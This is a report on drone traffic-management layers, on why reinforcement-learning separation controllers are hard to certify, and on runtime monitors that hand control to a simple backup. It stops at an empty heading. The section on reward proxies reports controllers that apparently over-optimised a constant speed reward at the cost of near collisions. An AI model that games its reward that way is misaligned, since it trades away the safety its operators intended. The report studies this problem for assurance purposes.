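# Explainable rule-based safety monitors for learned controllers in drone traffic management

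## How drone traffic is kept apart

Unmanned aircraft system traffic management, or UTM, is the set of services and rules that keep drones apart at low altitude. Automated systems handle most of this by exchanging data, without a person directing each flight by voice. Researchers have proposed letting controllers trained by machine learning make some UTM decisions. The usual methods for showing that aviation software is safe don't suit such controllers well, so some researchers leave the trained controller unchanged and add a separate safety monitor. The monitor is built from rules that a person can read, and it can raise an alarm or hand control to a simpler backup. How much time it has to act depends on which part of the traffic system the trained controller runs.

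### Who takes part

The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team's *UAS Traffic Management Conflict Management Model* gives the fullest description of the American system. It is a research concept, not a regulation, and it assigns each party a role. The operator, such as a delivery company, is responsible for the flight and tracks its own aircraft. A service provider checks the operator's plans against everyone else's and passes on alerts. Several providers share one network, and an operator may act as its own provider. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation authority, makes the rules, restricts airspace when necessary and can look up any flight, but it does not track or steer the drones. The drone reports its position and is programmed with the automatic responses it needs if its radio link to the ground fails.

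The concept covers drones of up to 55 pounds, flying at first below 400 feet and mostly in uncontrolled airspace, where air traffic control offers no separation service. Human controllers would not be able to see all the traffic there. Many crewed aircraft at those altitudes carry no transponder, and ordinary radar often cannot resolve something as small as a delivery drone, according to Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station's *Distributed Multi-Hazard Monitoring System for High-Density BVLOS Operations*, a report to the FAA on a ground-based camera system. Giving voice instructions to each aircraft would also not scale to dense traffic, where monitoring would require, by the same report's estimate, following 25 to 50 or more objects at once and, in many cases, detecting a new one within half a second to five seconds.

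### One delivery, layer by layer

Suppose a drone is to carry a meal from a shop in a Dallas suburb to a house two miles away.

**Strategic deconfliction** removes conflicts between planned flights before take-off. The operator describes the flight as a chain of boxes in space and time, each with an outline on the map, a floor, a ceiling, a start time and an end time. The service provider adds buffers and compares the boxes with all others on the network. Two boxes conflict only if their outlines, height bands and time windows all overlap. Say the delivery crosses a park between 150 and 250 feet from 14:11 to 14:14, and another operator has declared the same park between 200 and 300 feet from 14:13 to 14:16. The boxes conflict from 14:13 to 14:14. The delivery can avoid this by leaving two minutes earlier or staying below 200 feet.

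The check returns a verdict on the plan, not a steering command. If there is a conflict, the operator can revise the plan, open an automated negotiation with the other operator, or fly anyway, provided that both know of the overlap and have some way to keep the drones apart in flight. A flight can therefore pass through this layer with a known conflict still in its plan. There is plenty of time at this stage because the drone is still on the ground, and a delay only means a late delivery.

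**Conformance monitoring** checks an airborne drone's reported position against its approved plan. The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team defines three nested volumes: the space the operator means to use, a buffer around it, and the outer volume that other operators see. A drone that crosses the first boundary triggers a warning to its operator. A flight that has strayed changes from "active" to "non-conforming", and one that strays badly or for too long becomes "rogue" and must abort. The service provider notifies nearby operators of each change.

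The time other traffic then has to react depends on the buffers, which may include a minimum reaction time. Buffers also take up airspace. Operators who declare small boxes have fewer conflicts to resolve during strategic deconfliction, but a gust of wind is more likely to push their drones out of bounds and cause them to fail conformance monitoring. A separate onboard containment function can act by itself near a boundary by turning the drone, making it hover or releasing a parachute.

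**Tactical separation** means changing course or speed in flight to keep aircraft from getting too close to each other. It uses live data from positions shared by other operators, ground radar, cameras, messages between drones, and ADS-B Out, a radio signal in which an aircraft broadcasts its own position. Software merges the data into one track per aircraft, projects the tracks forward to predict how close the aircraft will come, and compares that distance with a minimum.

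Let *r* be the position of the other aircraft relative to the drone and *v* its relative velocity. If both hold course and speed, they are closest after *t* = −(*r*·*v*)/|*v*|² seconds, at a distance of |*r* + *t v*|. Suppose a second drone is 600 metres ahead and 30 metres to one side, and the two fly towards each other on parallel courses at 20 metres per second each. The closing speed is 40 metres per second, so they pass in 15 seconds, 30 metres apart.

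The output can be a dot on a map, a range of safe manoeuvres or one specific manoeuvre. A person may have to approve the manoeuvre, may only be able to veto it, or may have no part in it. The FAA's *There's More to VLOS Than Meets the Eye*, which gives safety advice to drone pilots, cites a US Navy finding that an undistracted pilot takes 12.5 seconds on average to react to another aircraft. In the 15-second example, that leaves 2.5 seconds for the drone to move, which is why researchers want automation here.

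Avoidance manoeuvres carry their own risks. A turn away from one aircraft can create a conflict with a third, and in dense traffic each manoeuvre makes the next flight path harder to predict. The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team considers a collision between two small drones a minor danger to people in the air, but worries that frequent avoidance manoeuvres among drones could raise the risk to aircraft carrying passengers.

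**Collision avoidance** is the last-moment manoeuvre made when separation has failed. It uses much the same sensor data as tactical separation but has a simpler aim, to get the two aircraft as far apart as possible as quickly as possible. It may ignore the delivery, the declared boxes and the no-fly zones. Because the radio link may be down, the FAA-NASA model requires this function to be automatic and on board for any flight beyond the pilot's sight. The model orders the layers in time but gives no fixed number of seconds for any of them, since the useful horizon depends on the sensors, the link and how sharply the drone can turn. For two small drones, reasonable estimates are seconds for collision avoidance and tens of seconds for tactical separation.

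### How close is too close

Research on these layers often uses two distances. A loss of separation occurs when two aircraft come closer than a set minimum. The collision distance is smaller, and coming closer than that counts as a collision or as a near miss in which only luck prevented one. For crewed aircraft, the established definition of a near mid-air collision is two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

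The aviation community broadly accepts that figure for a drone meeting a crewed aircraft, but there is no agreed figure for two drones. The crewed threshold reflects the loss of life in a mid-air collision, which a collision between two small drones does not directly cause. The drones in the example above, passing 30 metres apart at the same height, would have had a near mid-air collision by the crewed standard, though 30 metres is plenty of room for machines about a metre across. The FAA-NASA UTM Research Transition Team suggests deriving a drone-to-drone distance from how accurately the drones navigate, how dense the traffic is and how many people live below. For now, each simulation study picks its own minimum distance, so readers need to know that distance to interpret the study's loss-of-separation rate.

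### What operates in late 2026

Strategic deconfliction is in daily commercial use. *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), a press release from the food-delivery company Flytrex published by sUAS News, reports that Flytrex and its competitor Wing made about 8,000 deliveries in January and February 2026 in overlapping airspace at two sites near Dallas. At one site, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's delivery area. The companies' systems exchange flight plans and adjust them without phone calls. This exchange operates under an FAA evaluation that included seventeen service providers and operators.

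Flytrex reports that the system resolved every conflict between plans, with "zero airspace conflicts". This is good evidence that the pre-flight layer works at this volume, but weaker evidence about separation in the air, because the release gives no distances between aircraft in flight.

A shared service for tactical separation is further off. Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* describes a "digital air traffic controller" that Skypuzzler is still developing for denser traffic than today's. HSToday's *The Airspace Challenge Facing America’s Public Safety Drone Programs* describes UTM as a whole as being at an early stage, with little testing of priority between police and delivery drones.

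Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reports that Wing, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, and Robinson Helicopter, which makes light helicopters, disagree over how far to rely on strategic (pre-flight) versus dynamic (in-flight) deconfliction. The question matters most for aircraft that file no plan with the UTM network. If a helicopter inspecting a power line has not filed one, as may happen, comparing plans before takeoff cannot route a delivery drone around it.

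*TR 009 Preflight Deconfliction*, a technical report on dense drone traffic, simulated drones that all declared their plans. It found that pre-flight checks reduced the rate of losses of separation but also reduced the number of flights the airspace could take. Even at the lightest traffic simulated, losses of separation occurred about ten thousand times as often as in today's airspace. These results are consistent with the Dallas record because the simulated drones flew without one-way routes or assigned heights. Losses also rose in proportion to the rate of flights, so a method that is adequate in two suburbs may well fail over a city. On this evidence, pre-flight deconfliction is necessary but not enough at high density, which is why the in-flight layers attract so much research.

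### The Part 108 rule

The legal basis for routine flights beyond the pilot's sight in the United States is still a proposal. The FAA published it in August 2025 as Part 108, along with rules for the companies that provide traffic services. Crowell & Moring's *Landmark Proposed Rule May Open American Skies to Expanded Commercial Drone Deployments*, a law firm's summary, calls these companies automated data service providers and notes that an operator may serve as its own. The proposal covers aircraft that weigh up to 1,320 pounds, far above the limit in the FAA-NASA concept, and fly at up to 100 miles an hour. For riskier flights, those in controlled airspace or over populated areas, it would require strategic deconfliction, conformance monitoring and a means to detect and avoid other aircraft. The Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station observes that operators would have flexibility in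 how they meet those requirements.

Right of way was the most contentious issue. Under the proposal, a drone would have priority over a crewed aircraft unless that aircraft broadcasts its position, is taking off or landing, or is flying in the controlled airspace around larger airports or over the most densely populated areas. In that airspace and over those areas, the drone would also have to detect aircraft that broadcast nothing. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026), the notice that reopened the matter for two weeks in January 2026, reports that more than half of roughly 3,100 public comments dealt with right of way. Some commenters objected to making crewed aircraft yield at all. Others said that the detection equipment would be prohibitively expensive and that nobody had adequately proved that it improves safety.

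The final text went to the White House for regulatory review on 10 July 2026, but its substance was not yet public (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*). The FAA missed Congress's 7 December deadline, and the rule was still under review on 8 December (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). The final version may differ from the proposal, most of all on right of way, where the pilots' association AOPA has asked the FAA to keep the existing rules and require drones to avoid every aircraft, whether or not it is broadcasting its position.

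Counts of drone traffic are more reliable than forecasts. HSToday, citing the FAA, reports that total American drone deliveries are approaching one million. Flytrex and Wing's combined daily flights near Dallas rose by 215 per cent between January and February 2026, though one month's growth from a small base is a poor guide to the next decade. Acubed's *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, an undated article on work by Airbus and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, predicts a significant increase in air traffic over two decades, which is too vague to determine how much traffic a separation system must handle.

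### Where learned controllers come in

A learned controller is a decision function, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training rather than written rules. The most common way to train one for drone traffic management is reinforcement learning. In a simulator, the controller tries actions such as slowing down or turning left and receives a numerical reward. For example, it may gain points for progress towards the destination and lose many for a loss of separation. It gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. Researchers propose such controllers mainly for tactical separation, but also for collision avoidance and for timing departures in the strategic layer.

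The closest-approach formula above handles two aircraft that hold their course. With twenty aircraft that all react to one another, an engineer would have to write rules for a very large number of combinations. A learned controller can instead train on many of these combinations in simulated traffic, which makes it attractive for the tactical layer.

Learned controllers do not appear to have reached routine service in drone traffic management (UTM). The main check in strategic deconfliction compares the boxes of airspace declared for each flight, which is geometry and needs no training. Proposals to let a trained network choose headings or speeds in UTM are still research, most of it in simulation. Learning is also used in sensing, including in some of the camera trackers that the Texas A&M Engineering Experiment Station reviews, but a network that detects drones in video does not decide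 where aircraft fly.

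## Why learned controllers are hard to assure

Assuring a controller means giving evidence, before it enters service, that it will be safe enough. The difficulties are easiest to see in a real design. The NASA report *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained to steer one small drone around another. The team built the network to try out a simulation framework, not to fly it, and calls the results preliminary. But the team published nearly the whole design, so each difficulty can be traced to a specific part of it.

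### NASA's learned separation service

The service works in the tactical layer, from three minutes to one minute before two drones would nearly collide. In each training scenario, two drones start 4,000 metres from the point where their routes cross and fly at the same height at 20 metres per second, so they would meet after 200 seconds. One drone, the ownship, runs the learned controller, while the other, the intruder, keeps to its route. Once NASA's traffic simulator, Fe3, detects that the two are on course to collide, the controller's network chooses a heading for the ownship at every time step until the ownship has a clear line to its destination or the drones collide.

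The network receives ten numbers: the simulation time, the time left before the conflict, and two coordinates each for the ownship's position, the conflict's location, the distance between the drones and their relative velocity. It returns 91 numbers, one for each heading from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right of the original course. Each number is an estimate of the reward the drone will collect from then on if it takes that heading. After training, the drone takes the heading with the highest number. The network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each and about 15,000 adjustable numbers, or weights. It trains only on intruders from the right. When an intruder comes from the left, the software mirrors the scene across the ownship's route, runs the network and mirrors the output back.

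The reward has two parts. At each step it is

−0.002 × (energy used) + 0.001 × (distance gained towards the destination).

At the end of the encounter the drone receives

0.75 − 0.5 × *λ* − 0.001 × (extra energy compared with flying straight),

where *λ* is 1 if less than 60 seconds remained before the conflict and 0 otherwise.

During training, the software stores every step as a record of the situation, the heading, the reward and the next situation. It then draws records at random and adjusts the network's weights. Each adjustment moves the estimated value of the heading the drone took closer to *r* + 0.99 × *Q*, where *r* is the reward that followed and *Q* is the estimated value of the best heading in the next situation. A slower-changing copy of the network supplies *Q*, so the target shifts less as the weights change. At first the drone picks all its headings at random, and the random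 share falls gradually to a quarter, so that it keeps trying alternatives.

The team ran through 150 training scenarios 50 times and checked progress on another 100. The drone resolved a growing share of conflicts in both sets, and it resolved them earlier and farther from the intruder. In one flight it turned 35 degrees left, 57 degrees right, then 22 degrees left, back towards its goal. The results were still changing when training stopped, and the report does not compare the network with any other method.

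### No line of code to point to

Conventional assurance of aviation software starts with written requirements. Programmers write code to meet each one, and reviewers check that every requirement has corresponding code and tests and that all code traces to a requirement. For example, a hand-written separation rule might make a drone turn right by at least 20 degrees when another drone approaches head-on. A reviewer can find the lines of code that do this, and a tester can run them.

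The NASA controller's code only multiplies and adds. With different weights, the same code would run a network that steered into traffic. The controller's behaviour depends on its 15,000 weights, and no group of them corresponds to a rule about aircraft on the right. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) names three barriers to certification: the need for comprehensive requirements, a shortage of workable verification methods, and opaque designs. The lack of requirements is probably the most basic barrier, because even a perfect verification tool needs a requirement to check.

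The National Academies' *Assessing the Risks of Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2018) found that existing certification processes could not ensure the safety of highly autonomous systems that are adaptive (they keep learning) or nondeterministic (they may respond differently to the same input). If the operator of the NASA network freezes its weights after training, the network stops learning and always produces the same heading from the same ten input numbers. This makes tests repeatable but does not provide the requirements that the network must meet.

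### The reward is a proxy

The NASA report's summary describes the safety part of the reward as based on the closest lateral distance, but the printed formula doesn't include the distance between the drones. It deducts the same half point whether the drone resolves a conflict with 59 seconds left or collides. Taken literally, the formula would still give a drone that hit the intruder 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 points at the end, minus the energy penalty. The report lists no separate penalty for a collision, though the code may contain one. The trained drone learned to act early, which the team attributes to the energy this saves. If that is right, the drone's safety is partly a by-product of the energy model, and changing that model could alter how closely the drone passes other aircraft.

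Other teams include separation in the reward and still find a mismatch between reward and safety. *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning* (Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, TU Delft, 2024) deducted points for every time step that a drone spent too close to another. One long loss of separation therefore drew a larger penalty than several short ones, whereas the paper's main safety measure counted each loss once. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) rewarded aircraft for flying near their desired speed and penalised conflicts. The deepest network held the desired speed best, 72 per cent of the time against 70 for the shallowest, but had 0.037 near collisions per simulated run against 0.002. Aziz and Wei suspect that it over-optimised the speed reward,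 which arrives constantly, at the expense of the rarer penalties, but they also suggest that the larger network may have had too little training.

A designer can repair each mismatch after noticing it. It is much harder to show that none is left.

### Traffic that was not in the training set

NASA's training scenarios cover drones whose headings differ by 20 to 160 degrees. That range excludes two drones flying straight at each other, like the pair in the 15-second example above, and one drone overtaking another. The network's ten inputs don't include a third aircraft. The 100 checking scenarios are also randomly generated pairs, so success on them is no evidence about any of these cases. In a head-on meeting, the network would still return 91 numbers, with no indication that the case was outside its training range.

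In the Delft density study, Groot and colleagues trained one controller at 25 aircraft per square nautical mile and tested it at up to 300. It did badly in the denser traffic, apparently because it had learned to slow its climb and wait for a gap, which fails when there are no gaps. A controller trained at 2,000 aircraft per square nautical mile, far more than anyone expects, did better at most of the test densities than controllers trained at those densities. Training on harder traffic is therefore a partial remedy, because someone still has to guess in what ways the real traffic will be harder.

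Aziz and Wei trained networks on two crossing routes and tested them on other layouts, with uneven results. With the shallowest network, aircraft pairs spent about 30 seconds per run closer than the five-nautical-mile separation minimum where three routes merged, but about 1,570 seconds on randomly drawn routes. Near collisions remained very rare in both cases. Aziz and Wei attribute the random-route result partly to the fact that the network could change speed but not heading. The separation minimum they used is for crewed aircraft, so the durations do not carry over to drones.

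### Many drones running one policy

A policy is the learned mapping from situation to action. In NASA's scenarios only one drone uses the policy, but in service many drones would use it, and their combined behaviour can differ from anything in training.

Suppose two drones with the NASA policy are on courses that cross at right angles, each 4,000 metres from the crossing point. Drone A flies north, and drone B comes from A's right, flying west. B has the intruder on its left, so its software mirrors the scene. If the software also rotates each scene so that the drone's own route points north, as in training, both networks receive the same ten numbers and give the same answer, which B then mirrors back. If A turns 35 degrees left, B turns 35 degrees right, so each turns away from the other. Both then fly roughly north-west on courses 20 degrees apart and would still collide, after about 13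 and a half minutes instead of 200 seconds. Every later decision is also mirrored, so neither can pass behind the other. The network can turn a drone by at most 45 degrees, so the best they can do is fly side by side, away from at least one of their destinations. In practice, wind or sensor error would break the symmetry, but not in a way that anyone had designed.

Learned controllers can also develop their own conventions. In *Multi-UAV Conflict Resolution with Graph Convolutional Reinforcement Learning* (2021), groups of three or four drones started without any traffic rules and learned to turn left in most cases. This worked among drones that shared the convention, but when crewed aircraft meet head-on, the rule is for both to turn right.

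*Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger example. It simulates two delivery companies with ten drones each, flying routes that merge and cross over Frisco, a suburb of Dallas. Each company trained its own policy for slowing down and speeding up. When one fleet had faster drones with longer-range sensors, two learned policies still produced 0.22 near collisions per run, counting any approach within 100 metres. The figure fell to 0.006 when the weaker fleet followed hand-written rules instead. The researchers suspect that in dense traffic one drone's manoeuvre delays or confuses the response of others. A learned policy was safest beside a partner with fixed rules, which is consistent with much of the remaining danger coming from the interaction between fleets. When both fleets used learned policies,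 the weaker one also took more than a fifth longer to deliver, although no one had decided that it should give way.

### No reasons given

After the NASA drone turns 35 degrees left, an investigator can recover the network's ten inputs and 91 outputs. The outputs show that 35 degrees left had the highest estimated reward, but not which feature of the encounter made it so, or whether the same feature would lead to a bad choice in another encounter. The survey *Conflict Detection, Resolution, and Collision Avoidance for Decentralized UAV Autonomy* (D'Apolito, Fanta-Jende et al., 2025) links this opacity to assurance because it makes the system's reaction to new conditions harder to predict. The survey adds that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency treats explainability as one of the foundations for certifying such systems.

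The opacity of learned controllers matters partly because tests alone cannot establish that they are safe. If tests could show that a controller almost never failed, a reviewer might not need to know how it worked.

### How much testing would be enough

If failures happen independently and at a constant rate of *λ* per flight hour, the chance of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−*λn*). Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives

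*λ* = −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate after *n* hours without a failure. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* hours would be less than one in twenty.

Suppose a regulator asks for evidence that collisions happen less than once in ten million flight hours. The controller must then fly 3 ÷ 0.0000001, or 30 million, hours without a failure. A thousand drones flying day and night would need almost three and a half years. A single failure would raise the total to about 47 million hours. The million or so drone deliveries made in the United States to date would come to only about 170,000 hours if each took ten minutes. Retraining the network also produces a new controller, to which the old hours do not strictly apply.

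The bound limits simulated results just as severely. If the NASA drone had resolved all 100 of its checking scenarios, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 per cent per conflict. Sharifi and colleagues evaluated each combination of policies over 300 runs, or roughly 800 flight hours. A perfect record over that time would show only that near collisions occur less than once in about 270 hours. For the two learned policies on unequal drones, they recorded about one near collision every 12 hours, though in traffic they had deliberately crowded.

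Simulators can accumulate flight hours far faster than aircraft can. Aziz and Wei used about 75 days of simulated traffic just to train a network. But simulated hours count towards the 30 million only if the simulator reproduces rare circumstances, such as a faulty position report or an erratic pilot, about as often as they really occur. For events that happen once in ten million hours, there is hardly any data to check this against.

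### Searching for failures

Testers can also search for failures deliberately. In adaptive stress testing, a second learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator. For the NASA drone, these might be errors in the reported position, gusts, or a badly timed turn by the intruder. The program earns a reward for causing a collision, and a larger one if the disturbances were likely. Over many runs, it learns which plausible sequences of events make the controller fail. It can find in hours failures that random simulation might take years to find, and it records each one so that engineers can replay it.

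Baheri and colleagues point out that the search can miss very sparse failures and tends to return variations on failures it has already found. They propose exploring widely in a crude, fast simulator and using the results to guide the search in a slower, more realistic one. In a small grid-world test, this found more failures with fewer runs of the realistic simulator.

Even a very good failure search does not prove that no failures exist when it finds none. The failures it does find do not directly give a failure rate, because the search program is designed to cause them. Failure search is best for improving a controller or rejecting a bad one, and provides much weaker grounds for accepting a good one.

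### Proving things about the network

A proof would avoid the sampling problem because it covers every input in a range. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that gives one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. According to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020), its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in tables of more than two gigabytes, too large for older avionics. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the tables in about three megabytes. Unlike these networks, the NASA controller has no reference tables to imitate.

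To verify a property, an engineer states a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. One property for ACAS Xu is that the network must advise a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. A verifier either proves that no input in the range breaks the condition or finds one that does.

It does this by using the range of a neuron's inputs to calculate limits on its output. For example, a neuron might compute 2*x* − 3 and replace any negative result with zero. If *x* lies between 1 and 2, then 2*x* − 3 lies between −1 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 1. Repeating this layer by layer gives outer limits on the network's final outputs. If all outputs within those limits satisfy the condition, the proof is finished. If the limits are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into two cases and checks each separately. In this example, it would split at *x* = 1.5, where the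 neuron switches on. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 such neurons and so up to 2^300 combinations of on and off. Good verifiers rule out most of them in bulk, but the worst-case computing time grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

The ACAS Xu results show that verification can find violations of a property but normally does not measure how common they are. One property requires that "clear of conflict" never get the highest score, which marks the worst choice in these networks, when the intruder is distant and much slower. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that this property fails on 34 of the 45 networks. A verifier normally stops at one counterexample, so its answer does not distinguish one isolated failure from a whole region of bad advice. For one network, the paper estimated at least 23,547 violations among inputs rounded to three decimals.

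These properties also concern one decision at a time, while a collision results from a sequence of decisions and the aircraft's motion between them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the decisions and the motion together. They started from every state in which the aircraft were already too close and worked backwards, second by second, to see whether a normal starting state could lead there. They found collisions even when they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight. With tighter limits on the ownship's speed, they proved that a version that rounded its inputs to a grid was safe. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) likewise proved the safety of two simplified systems modelled on early versions of ACAS X, the family to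 which ACAS Xu belongs. These proofs apply to a pair of aircraft and depend on stated assumptions about how they move.

Tools for verifying neural networks continue to improve. Thirteen took part in the field's annual competition in 2026, compared with eight teams in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), nevertheless write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that verification "remains an open problem". Tools had at most six hours for each set of problems, and an unfinished problem scored nothing. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds at every step, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network.

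The 2026 competition also introduced a new format for stating properties. The old format could not express properties that involve running the same network more than once, such as those about two drones sharing a policy. The new format allows several networks in one property, which makes such properties easier to state. Verifying them for twenty drones over several minutes is still well beyond the pairwise proofs described above.

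The main obstacle for the NASA network is missing requirements, not size. It has 192 hidden neurons, fewer than a single ACAS Xu network, and current tools could probably answer many questions about its individual decisions. But someone would first have to write those questions down as requirements.

### The case for using them anyway

Supporters of learned controllers can argue that hand-written methods are easier to inspect but may be worse at keeping drones apart. The evidence for this is decent, though all of it comes from simulation. In the Frisco study, two learned policies had 71 per cent fewer near collisions than two sets of hand-written rules when the fleets had unequal drones, and 43 per cent fewer when the drones were equal. The team had strengthened the rules for the comparison, but the learned fleets took longer to deliver. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution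 Under Uncertainty* (Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned controllers had fewer losses of separation than a standard hand-written method when reported positions contained random errors. This was true even for a network trained without such errors.

*Policy Analysis of Safe Vertical Manoeuvring using Reinforcement Learning* (Groot, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) examines why a learned controller might do better than a hand-written one. In the study, drones climbed or descended through layers of cruising traffic that did not give way. Four learned controllers were compared with Modified Voltage Potential, a hand-written method that acts only when a loss of separation is predicted and then takes the shortest way out. In dense traffic, such methods tend to cause secondary conflicts with other aircraft.

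The researchers plotted each controller's average action against the predicted time and distance of closest approach. A controller that reacted only to conflicts would show a sharp edge at 50 metres, the separation minimum. Only the controller limited to changing vertical speed showed this edge. The other three also manoeuvred when no conflict was predicted, making small, early corrections that widened their margins. Two of these three had fewer secondary conflicts than the hand-written method with the same freedom of movement.

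One of them, which controlled horizontal speed and heading, also had fewer losses of separation because it got into fewer conflicts. It was worse than the hand-written method at resolving conflicts once they arose, with 0.33 per cent ending in a loss of separation, against 0.15 per cent. The controllers that set only vertical speed or all three motions did less well. They climbed slowly and so spent longer in the traffic.

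The Delft group's later density study, with controllers trained and tested at the same density, shows how much the comparison depends on the traffic. Its hand-written method is a variant of Modified Voltage Potential.

| Aircraft per square nautical mile | Losses of separation per 1,000 climbs or descents, hand-written | Same, learned | Change with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 | +88% |
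| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 | +86% |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 | −17% |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | −3% |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | +12% |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | −30% |

In light traffic the learned controller had almost twice as many losses of separation as the hand-written method, and its advantage in dense traffic was uneven. The controller trained at 2,000 aircraft per square nautical mile did better, roughly matching the hand-written method at the lowest densities and beating it at higher ones. The reply is therefore correct about dense traffic, at least in simulation and with suitable training.

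These figures do not solve the assurance problem, however. They are all averages over events that happen at least several times per thousand manoeuvres, so they provide little information about a failure that might occur once in ten million hours. A controller can be safer than another on average and still have a rare, severe fault that the other lacks.

Groot and colleagues suggest studying what the learned controllers do and adding the useful behaviors, such as acting early, to hand-written methods. Baheri and colleagues would keep the network and check its decisions during flight, with a simpler controller ready to take over.

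## How an independent monitor takes over from a learned controller

Engineers use the term "runtime assurance" for this arrangement of learned controller, monitor and backup. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to a 1998 proposal called the simplex architecture, in which a simple, well-understood controller protects a system from a complicated one that performs better. The safety argument rests on the simple parts, so it still holds after engineers retrain the network, and they don't have to restart the count of test hours. The network still has to perform reasonably well, because a drone that keeps switching to its backup will complete few deliveries.

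The arrangement has five parts. The learned controller proposes a command. Input checks test the sensor data before any trusted part uses them. The monitor checks whether the learned controller may keep control. The switch connects either the learned controller or the backup controller to the autopilot, never both. The backup controller flies a simple manoeuvre, such as braking to a hover, that engineers have assured by conventional means.

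### Two control cycles

Suppose a delivery drone is flying at 20 metres per second straight towards a second drone, which is hovering to lower a parcel. The two must stay at least 60 metres apart. The learned controller issues a command every tenth of a second. The backup controller brakes at 5 metres per second squared and then hovers, so the drone needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop.

In one cycle the drones are 151 metres apart. The input checks compare this distance with the previous one, which should be about 2 metres longer, and pass the data on. The network commands the drone to hold course and speed. The monitor calculates that this would reduce the distance to 149 metres, and that the backup could then still stop the drone at 109 metres. Because this is more than 60 metres, the monitor does not intervene, and the switch passes the network's command to the autopilot.

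Two and a half seconds later, the drone is 101 metres from its neighbour and the network's command is the same. One more step would bring the drone to 99 metres, and braking from there would stop it at 59. The monitor therefore selects the backup at once, and the drone stops at 61 metres.

When the monitor intervened, the drones were still 41 metres further apart than the rule requires. A monitor that intervened only once the drones broke the rule would have acted two seconds later, when they had no room left to stop.

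### Safe now, and still recoverable

The **safe set** contains every state that satisfies the safety rule at this moment. Here a state is a distance *r* and a closing speed *v*, and the safe set is every state with *r* ≥ 60. The **recoverable set** is smaller. It contains the states from which the backup can keep the aircraft in the safe set from then on. For the braking drone, that means

*r* − 60 ≥ *v*²/10.

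A drone 80 metres from another and flying at 20 metres per second is safe but not recoverable, because it will stop only 40 metres from the other drone. The names for these sets vary between authors. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) calls the larger set the "constraint set" and the smaller one the "safe set".

The recoverable set depends on the backup as well as on the drone. If the backup turned instead of braking, with the same 5 metres per second squared of acceleration directed sideways, it would have to start 115 metres from the hovering drone instead of 100. The viability kernel is the largest set of states that permitted commands could keep safe. A better backup has a recoverable set closer to this kernel, so the learned controller can operate in more states.

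The monitor hands over to the backup if the next step could take the aircraft out of the recoverable set. If the flight starts inside the set, this rule keeps the aircraft safe however the network chooses its commands. At each check, either every state the aircraft could reach by the next check is also inside the set, or the backup takes over while the aircraft is still inside and, by definition, keeps it safe. A monitor that can't read the network's commands must allow for the worst one. In the example, that is full acceleration for a tenth of a second, which moves the handover point from 102 metres to 104.

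For one hovering obstacle the recoverable set has a formula. For a real aircraft among several others it usually doesn't, and the monitor can instead simulate the backup from the current state. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, express the result as one number:

*H*(*x*) = min { *h*_b(*x* after *T* seconds of backup), lowest value of *h* during those *T* seconds }.

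Here *h* is the margin to the safety rule, and *h*_b is zero or more only in end states that the backup can hold indefinitely. The state *x* is recoverable if *H*(*x*) is zero or more. In the example, at 101 metres, the lowest margin on the way to a hover is 1 metre.

Hobbs and colleagues point out that simulation handles changing surroundings better than a precomputed set does, but that longer forecasts are more sensitive to noise. Simulation also checks only a finite number of moments. Two drones closing at 60 metres per second get 6 metres closer in a tenth of a second, so a brief violation could occur between two checks.

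Choosing an end state is harder in traffic than these definitions suggest. Hobbs and colleagues give coming to rest as the usual end state for aircraft that can hover, and circling for fixed-wing aircraft. A hovering drone will not hit a building, but another aircraft can still fly into it. The guarantee for the braking drone therefore assumes that its neighbour does not move. Any such guarantee in drone traffic depends on an assumption about what the other aircraft will do, and may fail if that assumption is wrong.

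### Switching, filtering and blending

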